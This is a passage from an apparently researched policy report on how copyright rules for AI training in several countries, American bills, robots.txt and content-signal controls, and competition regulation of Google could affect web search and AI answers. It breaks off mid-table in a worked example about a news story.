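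Australia allows "fair dealing" for listed purposes such as research, criticism and news reporting, and has some narrow exceptions for temporary copies. In *Copyright and the Digital Economy*, completed in 2013, the Australian Law Reform Commission examined whether these covered technical uses that search engines rely on, such as caching and indexing. Google and other technology companies argued that the law left such uses exposed to infringement claims. The Commission recommended replacing several of the narrow exceptions with an American-style fair use defence, and discussed text and data mining in the same chapter as caching and indexing.

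The Productivity Commission also recommended fair use in 2016, but no government has enacted it. In 2018, parliament extended legal protection for online intermediaries to libraries, schools and cultural institutions, but not to commercial search engines.

Australians nevertheless use search engines every day, probably because the large engines do most of their copying abroad and Australian website owners want visitors. This counts against the claim that search cannot exist without a legal right to mine text. But a company that wanted to build an index on Australian servers would have to depend on owners' goodwill and an untested argument about consent. The comparison between indexing and mining is also older than the dispute over chatbots. The 2013 report grouped the two together because law reformers, who had no stake in generative AI, thought both needed the same flexible defence.

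### India

In December 2025 India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper that proposed letting AI developers train on any work they could lawfully access. Copyright owners could not refuse, but developers would owe royalties once they commercialised their systems. A central body would collect the money and pass it to collective management organisations, which would pay the owners they represent. The UK Government describes this scheme as statutory licensing, or a mandatory blanket licence. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and asked for a text and data mining exception without royalties.

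A licence of this kind avoids some of the dangers to search. It makes copying legal, so no court has to decide whether training resembles indexing. It also has no opt-out, so there are no notices that could interfere with search crawlers. Owners who disliked the licence could still put their pages behind paywalls, as the British government predicted for its own broad exception.

The proposal covers the training of AI systems, but it is unclear which parts of a search engine count as AI systems. A keyword index involves no training, so it should be outside the scheme. An AI answer comes from a trained generative model, so the model's developer would pay. A trained ranking model is harder to classify because it generates nothing, but it is an AI system in the ordinary sense and its developer profits from it.

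The cost would depend heavily on which revenue counted. Imagine a search company that earns $50 million a year, of which $5 million comes from AI answers, and suppose the royalty were 1 per cent. If only the AI answers counted, it would owe

0.01 × $5 million = $50,000

The company would owe $500,000 if its use of a ranking model brought all its revenue into the calculation. A profitable company could afford either amount, but the $500,000 would be a charge on ordinary search. The eventual law could prevent that with a sentence excluding models that only rank or retrieve.

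Since 2012, India's Copyright Act has allowed transient or incidental storage of a work to provide links or access, unless the owner has expressly prohibited it or the person storing the work has reason to think the copy is infringing. This is closer to a search exception than anything in British or Australian law. But like the European exception for temporary copies, it hardly covers a page that a search engine keeps for weeks.

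The Indian consultation closed on 6 February 2026. When the British government published its report in March, India had not yet announced a response.

### The five countries compared

The table separates current law from proposals because the British and Indian plans would have had quite different effects from the present rules.

| Country and rule | Permitted purpose | Opt-out | Payment | Treatment of search |
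|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, in force | Any use not aimed at enjoying the work's expression, including commercial analysis | No general right; web search services must respect signals such as robots.txt | None | Separate exception for indexing and small extracts |
| Singapore, in force | Computational data analysis for any purpose | None, and contracts cannot exclude it | None, though owners may charge for access | Not named; indexing and ranking fit, but snippets need fair use |
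| Britain, in force | Analysis for non-commercial research; some temporary copies | Not needed for commercial mining, which has no exception | By licence | No exception for a commercial index |
| Britain, 2022 proposal, dropped | Mining for any purpose | None | None, though owners could charge for access | Not named; indexing would probably have fitted |
| Britain, 2024 proposal, no longer preferred | Mining for any purpose | Yes, in machine-readable form | By licence for works opted out | Sites could have refused some crawlers and admitted search |
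| Britain, Lords clauses, rejected | No new permission | Separate crawlers that owners could exclude | By licence | Search crawlers within the wording; some protection for sites' place in results |
| Australia, in force | Listed fair dealing purposes; no mining exception | Not needed for mining | By licence | No exception for a commercial index; two reviews recommended fair use |
| India, proposed | AI training on lawfully accessed works | None | Royalties once a system is commercialised | Keyword index outside the scheme; ranking models depend on the definition of an AI system |

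## American bills on AI training and how far their wording reaches

Cory Doctorow has warned that it may be impossible to write a law against AI training without harming search. American legislators have drafted bills against which this warning can be tested. Some would make companies liable for using works without permission, while others would only make them disclose which works they used. None of the bills discussed here had become law by late November 2026. The federal ones will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

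The White House opposes part of this effort. Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, reports that the White House asked Congress in its March 2026 framework not to interfere with the courts' decision on whether training is fair use.

### Bills that would create liability

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* on 21 July 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill would let people sue anyone who "appropriates, uses, collects, processes, sells, or otherwise exploits" their covered data without their express consent in advance. Covered data includes material that "is generated by an individual and is protected by copyright".

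Under the bill's definitions, this list of verbs "includes" training a generative AI system. "Includes" normally introduces examples rather than a complete list, and a crawler collects and processes pages, so the bill, read literally, would apply even to a keyword index, which involves no AI.

A search company would have few defences. An open robots.txt file would not count as consent, because the bill requires "a clear, affirmative act" by which the individual agrees to the specific use. Fair use would not help either, because it is a defence to copyright infringement and this would be a separate claim. The National Law Review's *Senators Introduce Legislation to Curb Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025) says the bill would make fair use effectively meaningless for AI companies. On the literal reading, the fair use rulings that search engines won over thumbnails and snippets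 would not protect them from this claim. Each successful claimant could recover at least $1,000, so an index of pages by 1 million people would expose its owner to $1 billion in claims, before any punitive damages.

Covered data also includes any information that relates to a specific person. In the three-page web, the new mayor could sue a search engine for indexing page 3, which reports the election, and could sue the newspaper for publishing it. Judges would surely look for a way to avoid that result, and the constitutional protection of free speech would give them one. They might decide that the bill covers only acts that resemble generative training.

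The sponsors describe the bill more narrowly than it is worded. *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, a release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, says the bill would stop AI companies from training on copyrighted works without permission. But in the same release Blumenthal complains about companies that collect, monetise or share personal information, which suggests that the bill's broad verbs are there to protect privacy. Those verbs also describe what a search crawler does.

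Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposal is more closely tied to AI. In March 2026 she released a discussion draft known as the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would amend the Copyright Act so that unauthorised copying or "computational processing" of copyrighted works for "training, fine-tuning, developing, or creating artificial intelligence" could never be fair use.

The draft uses a 2020 statute's definition of artificial intelligence, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. A trained ranking model fits that definition because it predicts which pages a searcher will find useful. The draft also defines training to include "embedding" works to develop a system's capabilities. Google's RankEmbed turns pages into embeddings, so a copyright owner could argue that even running the finished model on a new page counts as training.

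A keyword index is probably safe, because it involves no machine learning and the draft removes fair use only for copying to create AI. A search company could copy a page for its index under fair use but need a licence to train its ranking model on the same page. If the company in the earlier example trained its ranking model on 1 million registered works without licences, it would have no fair use defence for the training, and its expected cost could rise from $37.5 million towards the full $750 million.

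A second rule would apply to AI answers. It would make AI-generated content an infringement if it "reproduces or derives from copyrighted works". The answer about the bridge takes only facts from pages 1 and 2, but it still derives from them in the everyday sense. A court might limit "derives" to its usual copyright meaning, which requires taking some of the author's expression. The rule could also affect snippets if a model chose them and a court treated choosing an extract as generating content.

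The draft would also presume that a distilled model, meaning a small model trained to imitate a larger one, contains copyrighted material unless the developer had clear and convincing evidence to the contrary. A small search company that distilled its ranking model from somebody else's language model could hardly produce that evidence, because it would not know what the larger model was trained on.

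Senator Marsha Blackburn's office describes the fair use provision as covering AI, without limiting it to generative AI, so the breadth appears to be deliberate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) lists the provision among those it thinks would damage American technological leadership. Mark Lemley, a law professor quoted in S&P Global's *Senate Republican AI proposal at odds with White House on copyright, liability* (2026), thinks the provision might lock in an oligopoly by exempting existing models, since new ones would have to learn from a small and unrepresentative set of public-domain works. Lemley was talking about AI in general, but the point applies equally to search ranking. A new search company's model could learn from Victorian novels that "shut" means "closed", but it would have no public-domain source for recent terms such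 as "e-bike".

Another part of Blackburn's draft explicitly mentions search engines. This part, a version of the COPIED Act, which senators introduced separately in April 2025, covers provenance information, meaning machine-readable data about where a piece of content came from. Search engines with at least $50 million in annual revenue or 25 million monthly users would not be allowed to separate this information from the content in a way that made it inaccessible to users. An image search engine might do that by accident if it discards the data stored in a photograph's file when it makes a thumbnail. It could fix this by copying the data into the thumbnail, so the rule would inconvenience search engines more than it would threaten them.

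The same part of the draft forbids companies from knowingly using works that carry provenance information to train "a system that uses artificial intelligence or an algorithm" without the owner's consent. Almost any software uses an algorithm, so this wording covers every trained ranking model. But the ban doesn't apply to pages that never had provenance information.

### Bills that would only require disclosure

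The TRAIN Act would help copyright owners find out whether a developer had used their work. Senator Marsha Blackburn is sponsoring it in the Senate with Peter Welch, Adam Schiff and Hawley, according to her office's *Blackburn, Welch Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators* (2025). Representatives Madeleine Dean and Nathaniel Moran introduced a matching House version in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *Congress introduces subpoena rights for AI trained content*. Blackburn also included the TRAIN Act in her own draft.

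Under that text, a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained on their work can ask a court clerk for a subpoena. The developer must then hand over copies of the owner's works that it used, or records identifying them. If it refuses, a court may presume that it copied the work, but the developer can rebut the presumption and still argue fair use.

The duty applies only to models that imitate their input data "in order to generate derived synthetic content". Keyword indexes and ordinary ranking models do not generate such content. Common Crawl would also be outside the Act, because a developer must have designed, produced, owned or substantially modified a generative model, and collecting data is not enough.

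The Act could reach ranking in one way, through its definition of a generative model, which includes "any subsequent variation", even one made by somebody else. If a search company adapted a generative language model to score pages, a copyright owner could argue that the result was still a generative model under the Act. The company would then have to answer subpoenas about the model, even though it generated no text.

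The CLEAR Act, which Schiff and John Curtis introduced on 10 February 2026, would require disclosure even if no copyright owner asked for it. Currier, a copyright blogger, quotes a Deadline report that companies would have to notify the Copyright Office of the copyrighted works in their training datasets before releasing a model. The duty would also apply to models already available to consumers, and the Office would publish the notices in a database. A keyword index has no training dataset, so there would be nothing to report for it. The Council for Innovation Promotion (2026), which campaigns for strong intellectual property rights, welcomed the bill.

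California's A.B. 412, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, got further than the others. The Assembly passed it 45 to 16 in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. Two Senate committees approved it in June 2026, but the California Senate Appropriations Committee held it back on 13 August, according to its *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026). Holding a bill back that late in California's two-year session normally kills it.

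GovBuddy's *AB 412* (2026) reproduces the last version of the bill. A copyright owner could have asked the developer of a generative model which of the owner's registered works it had used, and the developer would have had 30 days to answer. Each day of delay would have been a separate violation, worth at least $1,000. A developer who was 60 days late could therefore have owed $60,000, but only if the owner had first given notice and another 30 days to fix the violation.

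A.B. 412 defined generative AI as a system that "can generate derived synthetic content" resembling its training data. Because of the word "can", the bill might have covered a language model adapted to score pages for search, since such a model may still be able to write even if the company never uses it for that. The bill would not have covered a purpose-built ranking model.

The bill also exempted models trained only on datasets that anyone could get for free. A developer who trained only on Common Crawl and disclosed this could have used that exemption, even for a chatbot. Another clause protected information services from liability for other people's content unless they were acting as generative AI developers. A search engine could plausibly have claimed this protection, but it would rarely have needed it, since the bill penalized developers for failing to answer requests, not for hosting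 or indexing content.

### How the wording applies to search

The results below follow the literal wording of each text.

| Text | Main effect | Keyword index | Trained ranking model | AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Liability | Covered, unless courts read it narrowly | Covered, unless courts read it narrowly | Covered |
| Blackburn draft, fair use | Liability | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered, for both training and output |
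| Blackburn draft, provenance | Liability | Training ban does not apply; large search engines must keep provenance information accessible | Covered if it trains on works with provenance information | Covered if it trains on or generates from works with provenance information |
| TRAIN Act | Disclosure | Not covered | Not covered, unless adapted from a generative model | Covered |
| A.B. 412, final version | Disclosure | Not covered | Not covered, unless the model can generate content | Covered, with exemptions |

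The bills with the heaviest penalties also have the loosest definitions. The narrower disclosure bills define generative AI in a way that excludes most search technology, and legislators could use the same definition in a liability bill.

### The objections to A.B. 412

Technology companies and their allies fought hard against A.B. 412, mostly for reasons that had little to do with search. Joe Mullin of EFF wrote in Techdirt's *California's A.B. 412* (2025) that the bill rested on the assumption that nobody should be allowed to read, scrape or search the open web without paying. This overstates the bill, which never required payment. Mullin mentioned image search and book snippets only as examples of copying that courts had already accepted.

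In its June letter to a Senate committee, EFF (2026) likewise listed search engines among the technologies that courts had protected, and did not claim that A.B. 412 would apply to them. EFF did not mention search in a post that month about the bill's effects beyond big AI companies. EFF argues elsewhere that limits on training threaten search, so these omissions suggest that it did not see this bill as an example.

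EFF's main objection was that developers could not comply. The Copyright Office has no computer-searchable list of all registered works, and a single website may contain millions of posts and photographs with no reliable information about who owns them. EFF also complained that the bill would cover independent and open-source developers as well as large companies. The CalChamber (2025) letter, from a coalition led by California's chamber of commerce, said matching training data to registrations would be a massive undertaking even for the largest company.

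Bauer-Kahan answered some of this at a hearing on 8 June 2026. CalMatters' transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026), records her saying that the bill "does not say whether or how models can be trained" and does not change copyright law. She accepted amendments that removed the duty to catalogue every copyrighted work, so developers would have to check only the works that owners asked about. The later definition of a developer required commercial use, which met part of EFF's complaint about hobbyists.

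Ben Zhao, a computer scientist who supported the bill, told the senators that the technology for finding duplicate or very similar files was well established, and gave them a working program. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress replied for the opponents that a system loose enough to recognise altered copies would also produce false matches, and that no single method worked for text, pictures, sound and video. Both have a point, because software can easily find page 1 in a dataset but will have trouble deciding whether a rewritten version is similar enough to count.

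The testimony closest to search came from Chudi Iregbulem, whose three-person company runs a music app called Beatmatch. The app trains a model on what its users listen to and recommends music, concerts and other fans. He said A.B. 412 would make the company document every song its users had ever played. Beatmatch's model sounds much like a trained ranking model, and the bill would not have covered it if it only made recommendations. But Iregbulem also worried about paying lawyers to work out which of the app's outputs the bill covered. A small search company could have the same expense even if the bill covered none of its outputs.

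Neither Iregbulem nor Eisgrau mentioned search engines in his testimony. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) raised a related objection, that the bill covered AI systems used only inside a company. For example, a search engine company might privately use a generative model to write practice queries for its ranking model. The bill could have applied to that generative model even though searchers never saw its output.

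The software trade group BSA (2026) argued that states should not burden computational analysis that federal courts have held to be fair use. That argument would be much stronger against a bill that restricted analysis in general than against one that required developers of generative models to answer questions about their analysis.

### Two sample definitions

The following definitions are illustrations and do not come from any bill. The first would cover a trained ranking model:

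> **Illustration 1.** "Training" means copying or analysing a work in order to set the parameters of an artificial intelligence system.

The second would not:

> **Illustration 2.** "Training" means copying or analysing a work to set the parameters of a model that the developer uses, or lets others use, to generate text, images, sound or video.

The difference comes from the words after "parameters". Illustration 1 applies to any AI system, so it covers a model that learns from page 1 that "closed" and "shut" are related. Illustration 2 covers a model only if someone uses it to generate content. Illustration 2 also avoids the problem with "can" in A.B. 412, because a language model that only scores pages falls outside its definition even if it can write. Neither version covers a keyword index, which has no trained parameters, or the retrieval of pages for an AI answer, which would need a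 separate rule.

Illustration 2 leaves a loophole. A company could train a model on the whole web, use it only for ranking, and then adapt it a year later to write answers. It could claim that the original copying was for search and that the definition did not apply at the time. It could also sell the model to a chatbot developer that had copied nothing itself.

Adding "or any model derived from it" would close the loophole, but a search start-up that published a ranking model could then become liable because a stranger turned it into a chatbot. It would be fairer to hold liable whoever adapts the model to generate content, and to treat that adaptation as a new use of the works the model was trained on. That person would need to know which works those were, so the rule would work better if ranking companies kept records of their training data.

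## Whether a website can refuse training and stay in search results

Even a law that defined training perfectly could damage search if websites could not refuse training without also blocking search engines. The newspaper that publishes page 1 of the three-page web would have to accept training or lose the readers who find it through Google. It avoids that choice only if it can refuse training specifically and the company running the crawler can keep training separate from search indexing. How much a European opt-out harms search also depends on this separation, because a notice that reserves rights over all text and data mining may cover indexing too.

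### A file that allows search and refuses training

The newspaper could put this robots.txt file on its server:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

The first three lines let Google's search crawler and the crawler OpenAI uses for search in ChatGPT access the whole site. The next three lines list Google's control for AI training, OpenAI's training crawler and Common Crawl's crawler, and "Disallow: /" blocks all three. The last two lines allow every other crawler.

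The first three lines would have an effect only if the newspaper changed the last line from "Allow" to "Disallow". specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* lists among the common mistakes blocking the asterisk and forgetting that this also blocks Google.

The last line is also the hardest to get right. "Allow" admits any new AI crawler whose name the newspaper doesn't know, but "Disallow" blocks those crawlers and every new search engine too.

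### Crawlers with separate jobs

Several AI companies now run one crawler for search, another for training and a third that fetches a page when a user asks for it. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's as OAI-SearchBot, GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, and Anthropic's as Claude-SearchBot, ClaudeBot and Claude-User. OpenAI treats the settings for its search and training crawlers as independent. If a site allows both, the company may crawl it once and use the copy for both purposes.

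Robots.txt may not stop the third kind of crawler, which fetches a page when a user asks for it. In December 2025 OpenAI removed the wording that said ChatGPT-User, its crawler of this kind, would follow robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. So even if the newspaper refuses both of OpenAI's automatic crawlers, ChatGPT may still read page 1 when a user asks it to.

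Google-Extended is a name that Google looks for in robots.txt, not a separate crawler. Googlebot fetches the page whether or not the site refuses Google-Extended, and the refusal affects only what Google does with the copy. A newspaper that refuses GPTBot can check its server logs to see whether GPTBot stayed away, but it can't check Google's compliance this way.

### What Google's controls leave out

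Google-Extended covers the training of future Gemini models. It also covers grounding, Google's term for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in the Gemini app and in a service for software developers. Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Gemini/Vertex AI User Agent Documentation* quotes Google's assurance that Google-Extended affects neither a site's inclusion in Search nor its ranking. But it does not stop Google from using a page in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results, or in AI Mode, its conversational search.

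Until 2026, a site that wanted to stay out of those features had no control that applied to them alone. Google's *AI features and your website* pointed owners to controls such as "nosnippet", which forbids extracts, and "max-snippet", which limits their length. These work on AI features, but Search Engine Journal's *Google May Let Sites Opt Out Of AI Search Features* notes that they also affect snippets in ordinary results. The newspaper could therefore keep page 1 out of AI Overviews only by reducing its search result to little more than a title and a link.

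At a hearing in the American search case on 2 May 2025, a vice president of Google DeepMind confirmed that the training opt-out did not apply to AI products within search. Google had considered finer controls. According to techyes' *Google ai overviews search publisher data choice*, a copy of a report by The Verge, one option would have let publishers stop Google's models from consulting their pages in real time, but not from training on them. An internal document shown in the case called this option a "hard red line".

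Google has since offered a close version of that option. In June 2026 it began testing a switch in Search Console, its free service for website owners, with a group of British sites. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) quotes Google's announcement that the switch reached all websites worldwide on 31 August. A site that opts out disappears from AI Overviews and AI Mode, including the links in them. Google promises in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* not to use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere. The switch does not cover training. Google's *Search generative AI control* directs owners who want to limit training to Google-Extended, which now also covers the models that generate answers in Search.

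The main controls therefore have these effects:

| Owner's choice | Ordinary search result | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Training of Google's generative models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse Google-Extended | Unchanged | Page can still appear | Refused for future training |
| Opt out in Search Console | Unchanged | Page excluded | Not covered |
| Use "nosnippet" | Link without an extract | Page excluded | Not covered |
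| Refuse Googlebot | A bare link at most | Page excluded | Googlebot collects no text |

Refusing Google-Extended and opting out in Search Console together give the newspaper most of what it wants, but neither stops Google's ranking model from learning from page 1. On its help page, Google reserves the right to use opted-out content to help its systems "better understand" the language of queries and web pages. Opting out of AI features therefore does not make the ranking model worse, which is good for search.

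Google-Extended combines the choices about training and grounding, so a newspaper that wants links in the Gemini app cannot allow grounding there and refuse training. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide*, Google's new reports show how often a page appears in AI features but not how often people click on it. Website owners therefore cannot calculate how many visitors they would lose by opting out. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, reports that some publishers have signed new deals with Google that prevent them from opting out of AI indexing.

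AI features and ordinary results are also becoming harder to separate. Google sometimes puts Top Stories, a row of links to news articles, inside an AI Overview. A search specialist quoted in Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* expects sites that opt out to lose their place in that row, though Google has not confirmed this. If he is right, a promise that opting out won't affect ordinary results will protect sites less as more of those results move into AI features.

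### Signals that name the use

The alternative to naming crawlers is to name uses. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, introduced a line for robots.txt in 2025 that does this:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

A third setting, "ai-input", covers giving a model a page to use as source material when it writes. The line applies even to crawlers nobody has heard of yet, so it solves the problem with the asterisk. But Cloudflare defines "ai-train" as training or fine-tuning AI models, without limiting it to generative ones. A search company therefore can't tell whether it may train its ranking model on the page, because "search=yes" seems to allow it and "ai-train=no" seems to forbid it.

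An Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group called AI Preferences has been trying to agree on a common vocabulary, and its members have found "search" the hardest word to define. According to Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026), the broadest category in the draft they brought to Zürich in October 2025 was "automated processing". On its face, that would include building a keyword index. The members moved towards categories based on what a system produces instead of what it takes in, but Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025) says they left several key questions unresolved.

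By March 2026 the AI Preferences Working Group had removed the disputed terms for search and AI output from its draft. Some members worried that search engines would index only sites that consented to training, according to IETF's *AI Preferences Working Group Materials*. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a debate between two participants over whether a search engine that generates no content needs to train models on pages to rank them. If it does, a vocabulary that let sites refuse all training would make their search results worse.

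The draft of 19 August 2026 brought search back and sided with those who think ranking needs training. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define two uses. "Train-ai" means using a work to change the learned parameters of a model that is used to generate synthetic content. "Search" means using it in an application whose main purpose is to select works and direct people to them. The newspaper could write:

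```
train-ai=n, search=y
```

A keyword index counts as search if its results link to the original page and its snippets help people judge whether the page is relevant. A trained ranking model also counts if the company uses the model and its output only for search. This condition closes the loophole in the previous section's sample definition, because the newspaper's permission would no longer cover a ranking model once someone adapted it to write answers.

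Neither term covers AI answers. The draft excludes summaries from search, and "train-ai=n" does not refuse them either, because retrieving page 1 to write a summary does not change a model's parameters. A company that read the newspaper's line would have to record the newspaper's preference about AI answers as "unknown". Cloudflare's vocabulary is better for AI answers, while the IETF's is better for ranking models.

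The current wording is provisional. According to the draft, its contents do not reflect the group's consensus, and it expires on 20 February 2027 unless a newer version replaces it. A finished standard would only let sites state their preferences to companies. Keller and Thomson write that their specification does not ensure that anyone follows those preferences, and they leave any duty to do so to law or contract.

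EFF objects that such signals would endanger accessibility tools for people with disabilities and research that holds governments to account. It adds that publishers and technology companies dominate the IETF and want to build their business models into the internet's infrastructure. The August draft partly addresses the first objection by counting translation, transcription and text-to-speech as search, but only when they help present search results. A separate program that simplifies web pages for people with reading difficulties would not count as search.

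EFF's complaint about a veto over search is weaker, because websites have been able to turn away search crawlers since 1994. Websites would gain a new power to object to training while staying in search, but under the draft, their preferences don't affect copyright exceptions. An American developer that ignored a website's preference could therefore still argue fair use.

### How often websites make the distinction

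Researchers have mostly measured blocking by reading robots.txt files. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited about 14,000 web domains whose pages appear in three widely used training collections. They found that within a year, robots.txt restrictions had come to cover at least 5 per cent of the text in one collection, C4, and at least 28 per cent of the text from C4's most actively maintained and important sources. With restrictions in terms of service included, the restricted share of C4 was 45 per cent.

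*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) used Common Crawl's archives to trace changes in sites' robots.txt files. The share of sites blocking Googlebot, Google's search crawler, stayed stable from 2023 to 2025, while the share blocking GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, rose after OpenAI announced it. By 2025, 13.4 per cent of the 100,000 most popular sites and 25.2 per cent of the top 1,000 blocked GPTBot. Only 6.0 per cent of sites blocked the crawler of Perplexity, an AI search company.

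News sites refuse AI crawlers much more often. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 that spread misinformation. In May 2025, 60.0 per cent of the reputable sites refused at least one AI crawler, against 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. A developer who respects robots.txt may therefore end up with a less reliable selection of news than one who ignores it.

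The most recent count looked at companies that want attention. Mehri and colleagues drew a random sample of 600 websites of start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator and read their robots.txt files on 7 October 2026. Of the 569 sites that gave a usable answer:

- 467 named no AI crawler at all;
- 18 blocked at least one training crawler;
- 3 blocked at least one AI search crawler;
- 15 blocked a training crawler and left every AI search crawler open;
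- 26 had a Content-Signal line.

Of the 18 sites that refused training, 15 (83 per cent) stayed open to search, as the newspaper wants to do. The number is small, young software firms are not typical of the web, and the researchers run a company that measures visibility in AI search. Still, the result is consistent with the larger study's finding that owners who refuse training usually keep their sites open to search.

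These counts don't measure whether crawlers obeyed the rules. Mehri and colleagues cite an experiment in which Kim and others put test files on their own servers and found that compliance varied by type of crawler and fell as the rules became stricter.

### Archives, Common Crawl and small search engines

The stable figure for Googlebot is reassuring about Google, but site owners have more to lose by blocking Googlebot than by blocking any other crawler. The 2025 study found that 9.5 per cent of sites blocked Common Crawl's CCBot. Among the start-ups, slightly more sites blocked CCBot (13) than GPTBot (11). An owner who wants to keep a page out of the AI datasets built from Common Crawl has to keep it out of the whole archive, which also excludes it from the archive's other uses, including research like the 2025 study.

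The Internet Archive, which saves old versions of web pages for the public, has the same problem. In August 2025 Reddit told The Verge that it would stop the Archive from saving most of its pages, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the Archive. In January 2026 Nieman Lab, which reports on journalism, counted 241 news sites in nine countries that refused at least one of the Archive's crawlers. Most of them belonged to a single American newspaper group, so the count reflects that company's policy more than the press as a whole. But if a newspaper refuses the Archive's crawlers and later edits or deletes a story, there may be no public record of the original.

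Reddit provides the most direct evidence that a website's resistance to AI can also keep its pages out of search engines. In the summer of 2024, Reddit changed its robots.txt file to disallow all crawlers. 404 Media reported that recent Reddit posts then stopped appearing in Bing, DuckDuckGo and the small British engine Mojeek, but still appeared in Google, which had a licensing deal with Reddit. Reddit denied that the deal was the reason and said that some search companies could not or would not make enforceable promises about how they used its content, including for AI.

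That episode happened without any change in copyright law. Reddit could not tell from a crawler's name how its posts would be used, so it relied on contracts, and Google was much better placed to get one than Mojeek. A reliable "search only" signal would have helped small search engines only if Reddit had trusted them to obey it.

### Competition authorities and Google's single crawler

Websites can bargain with a small search engine by threatening to leave it, but they cannot do that with Google. Competition authorities have therefore had to consider whether Google should be allowed to use the same crawl for search and AI.

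Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone furthest in letting websites refuse AI training and stay in search results. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to set rules for the company's conduct. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June, obliges Google to let websites withhold their search content from the training, fine-tuning and grounding of its generative AI. Google may not respond by lowering their ranking or displaying their ordinary results differently. The rules took effect on 3 December 2026, except that Google has until 3 March 2027 to offer control over individual pages in its AI search features. They cover only AI output shown to users in Britain, and Google does not have to remove material its models have already learned from.

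During the consultation, Google argued that limits on training could harm search. It said it also used the models behind its AI features for other tasks, such as ranking. If publishers could keep their pages out of fine-tuning, Google said, it might become worse at judging how relevant those pages were, which would hurt the publishers. Some publishers replied that the generative and ranking systems were already separate.

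The CMA included fine-tuning anyway. It thought Google could limit any harm to ranking, partly because Google already had a huge index and could pay for content. Google later told the CMA that it could keep withheld pages out of the fine-tuning of models used only to generate answers. This is strong evidence that the largest search engine can separate generative training from ranking when a regulator requires it. It does not prove that the same is true of a small company, which may have to use one model for both.

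Many publishers wanted the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, as the House of Lords had proposed in its crawler clauses. The CMA agreed that this could work about as well as better controls but thought it would cost more. It cited an estimate that Googlebot made about half of all web crawls in May 2025. If a second Google crawler repeated all of those crawls, total crawling would rise by about half, and websites would bear part of the cost. Websites would also still have to trust Google, because it could pass pages between its search and AI systems.

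The decision is bad for archives in one way, because it gives newspapers that opt out with Google a good reason to block Common Crawl too. Google may not pay someone else to crawl a site that has opted out, but it may still use open datasets, such as Common Crawl's, that contain the site's pages. Publishers complained about this exception, but the CMA kept it because anyone can use such datasets.

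Some publishers also told the CMA that AI Overviews are now too prominent for them to leave. The CMA still expects the controls to strengthen publishers' bargaining position, but says it will bring forward further measures if publishers do not get a fair exchange of value.

In December 2025, the European Commission opened a competition investigation into whether Google imposed unfair terms on publishers or gave itself privileged access to their content, to the disadvantage of rival AI developers (SCL, *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reports the concern that Google used publishers' pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them or letting them opt out. Google's worldwide switch partly addresses the lack of an opt-out but not the lack of payment. The Commission has no legal deadline for finishing the investigation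 (European Interest, *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct*), and the CMA was still watching the case when it issued its June decision.

In the United States, the Justice Department asked for a publisher opt-out, among other remedies, in its search monopoly case against Google. Judge Amit Mehta declined to order it in September 2025, and both sides appealed his remedies decision in early 2026. American websites can now opt out of Google's AI search features only because Google chose to offer its British opt-out everywhere, and no American order prevents Google from withdrawing it.

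## AI answers inside search results

Search engines now write AI answers above their links, so one results page can contain both search links and AI output, which copyright owners want the law to treat differently. Their case depends largely on the idea that a search engine sends readers to a page while a chatbot replaces it. An AI answer above the links can do some of both, depending on what it takes from the page and what it leaves out.

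### One story, shown in three ways

Suppose the newspaper expands page 1 of the three-page web into a story of 75 words:

The council closed the old bridge on Monday after engineers found a crack in its eastern arch. The bridge had carried the town's traffic for ninety years. Buses will take the ring road, which adds 20 minutes to the trip to the hospital. The council expects repairs to last until May. On Thursday shopkeepers on the east bank will ask the mayor for compensation.

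Someone searches for "is the old bridge open". The search engine could show a snippet, a longer quotation or a generated summary:

| Form | Text shown | What the reader still needs the story for |
|---|---|---|
| Snippet | The council closed the old bridge on Monday after engineers found a crack … | How long the closure will last, how to get to the hospital, and the rest |
| Quoted extract | The council closed the old bridge on Monday after engineers found a crack in its eastern arch. Buses will take the ring road, which adds 20 minutes to the trip to the hospital. | When the bridge should reopen, and what the shopkeepers want |
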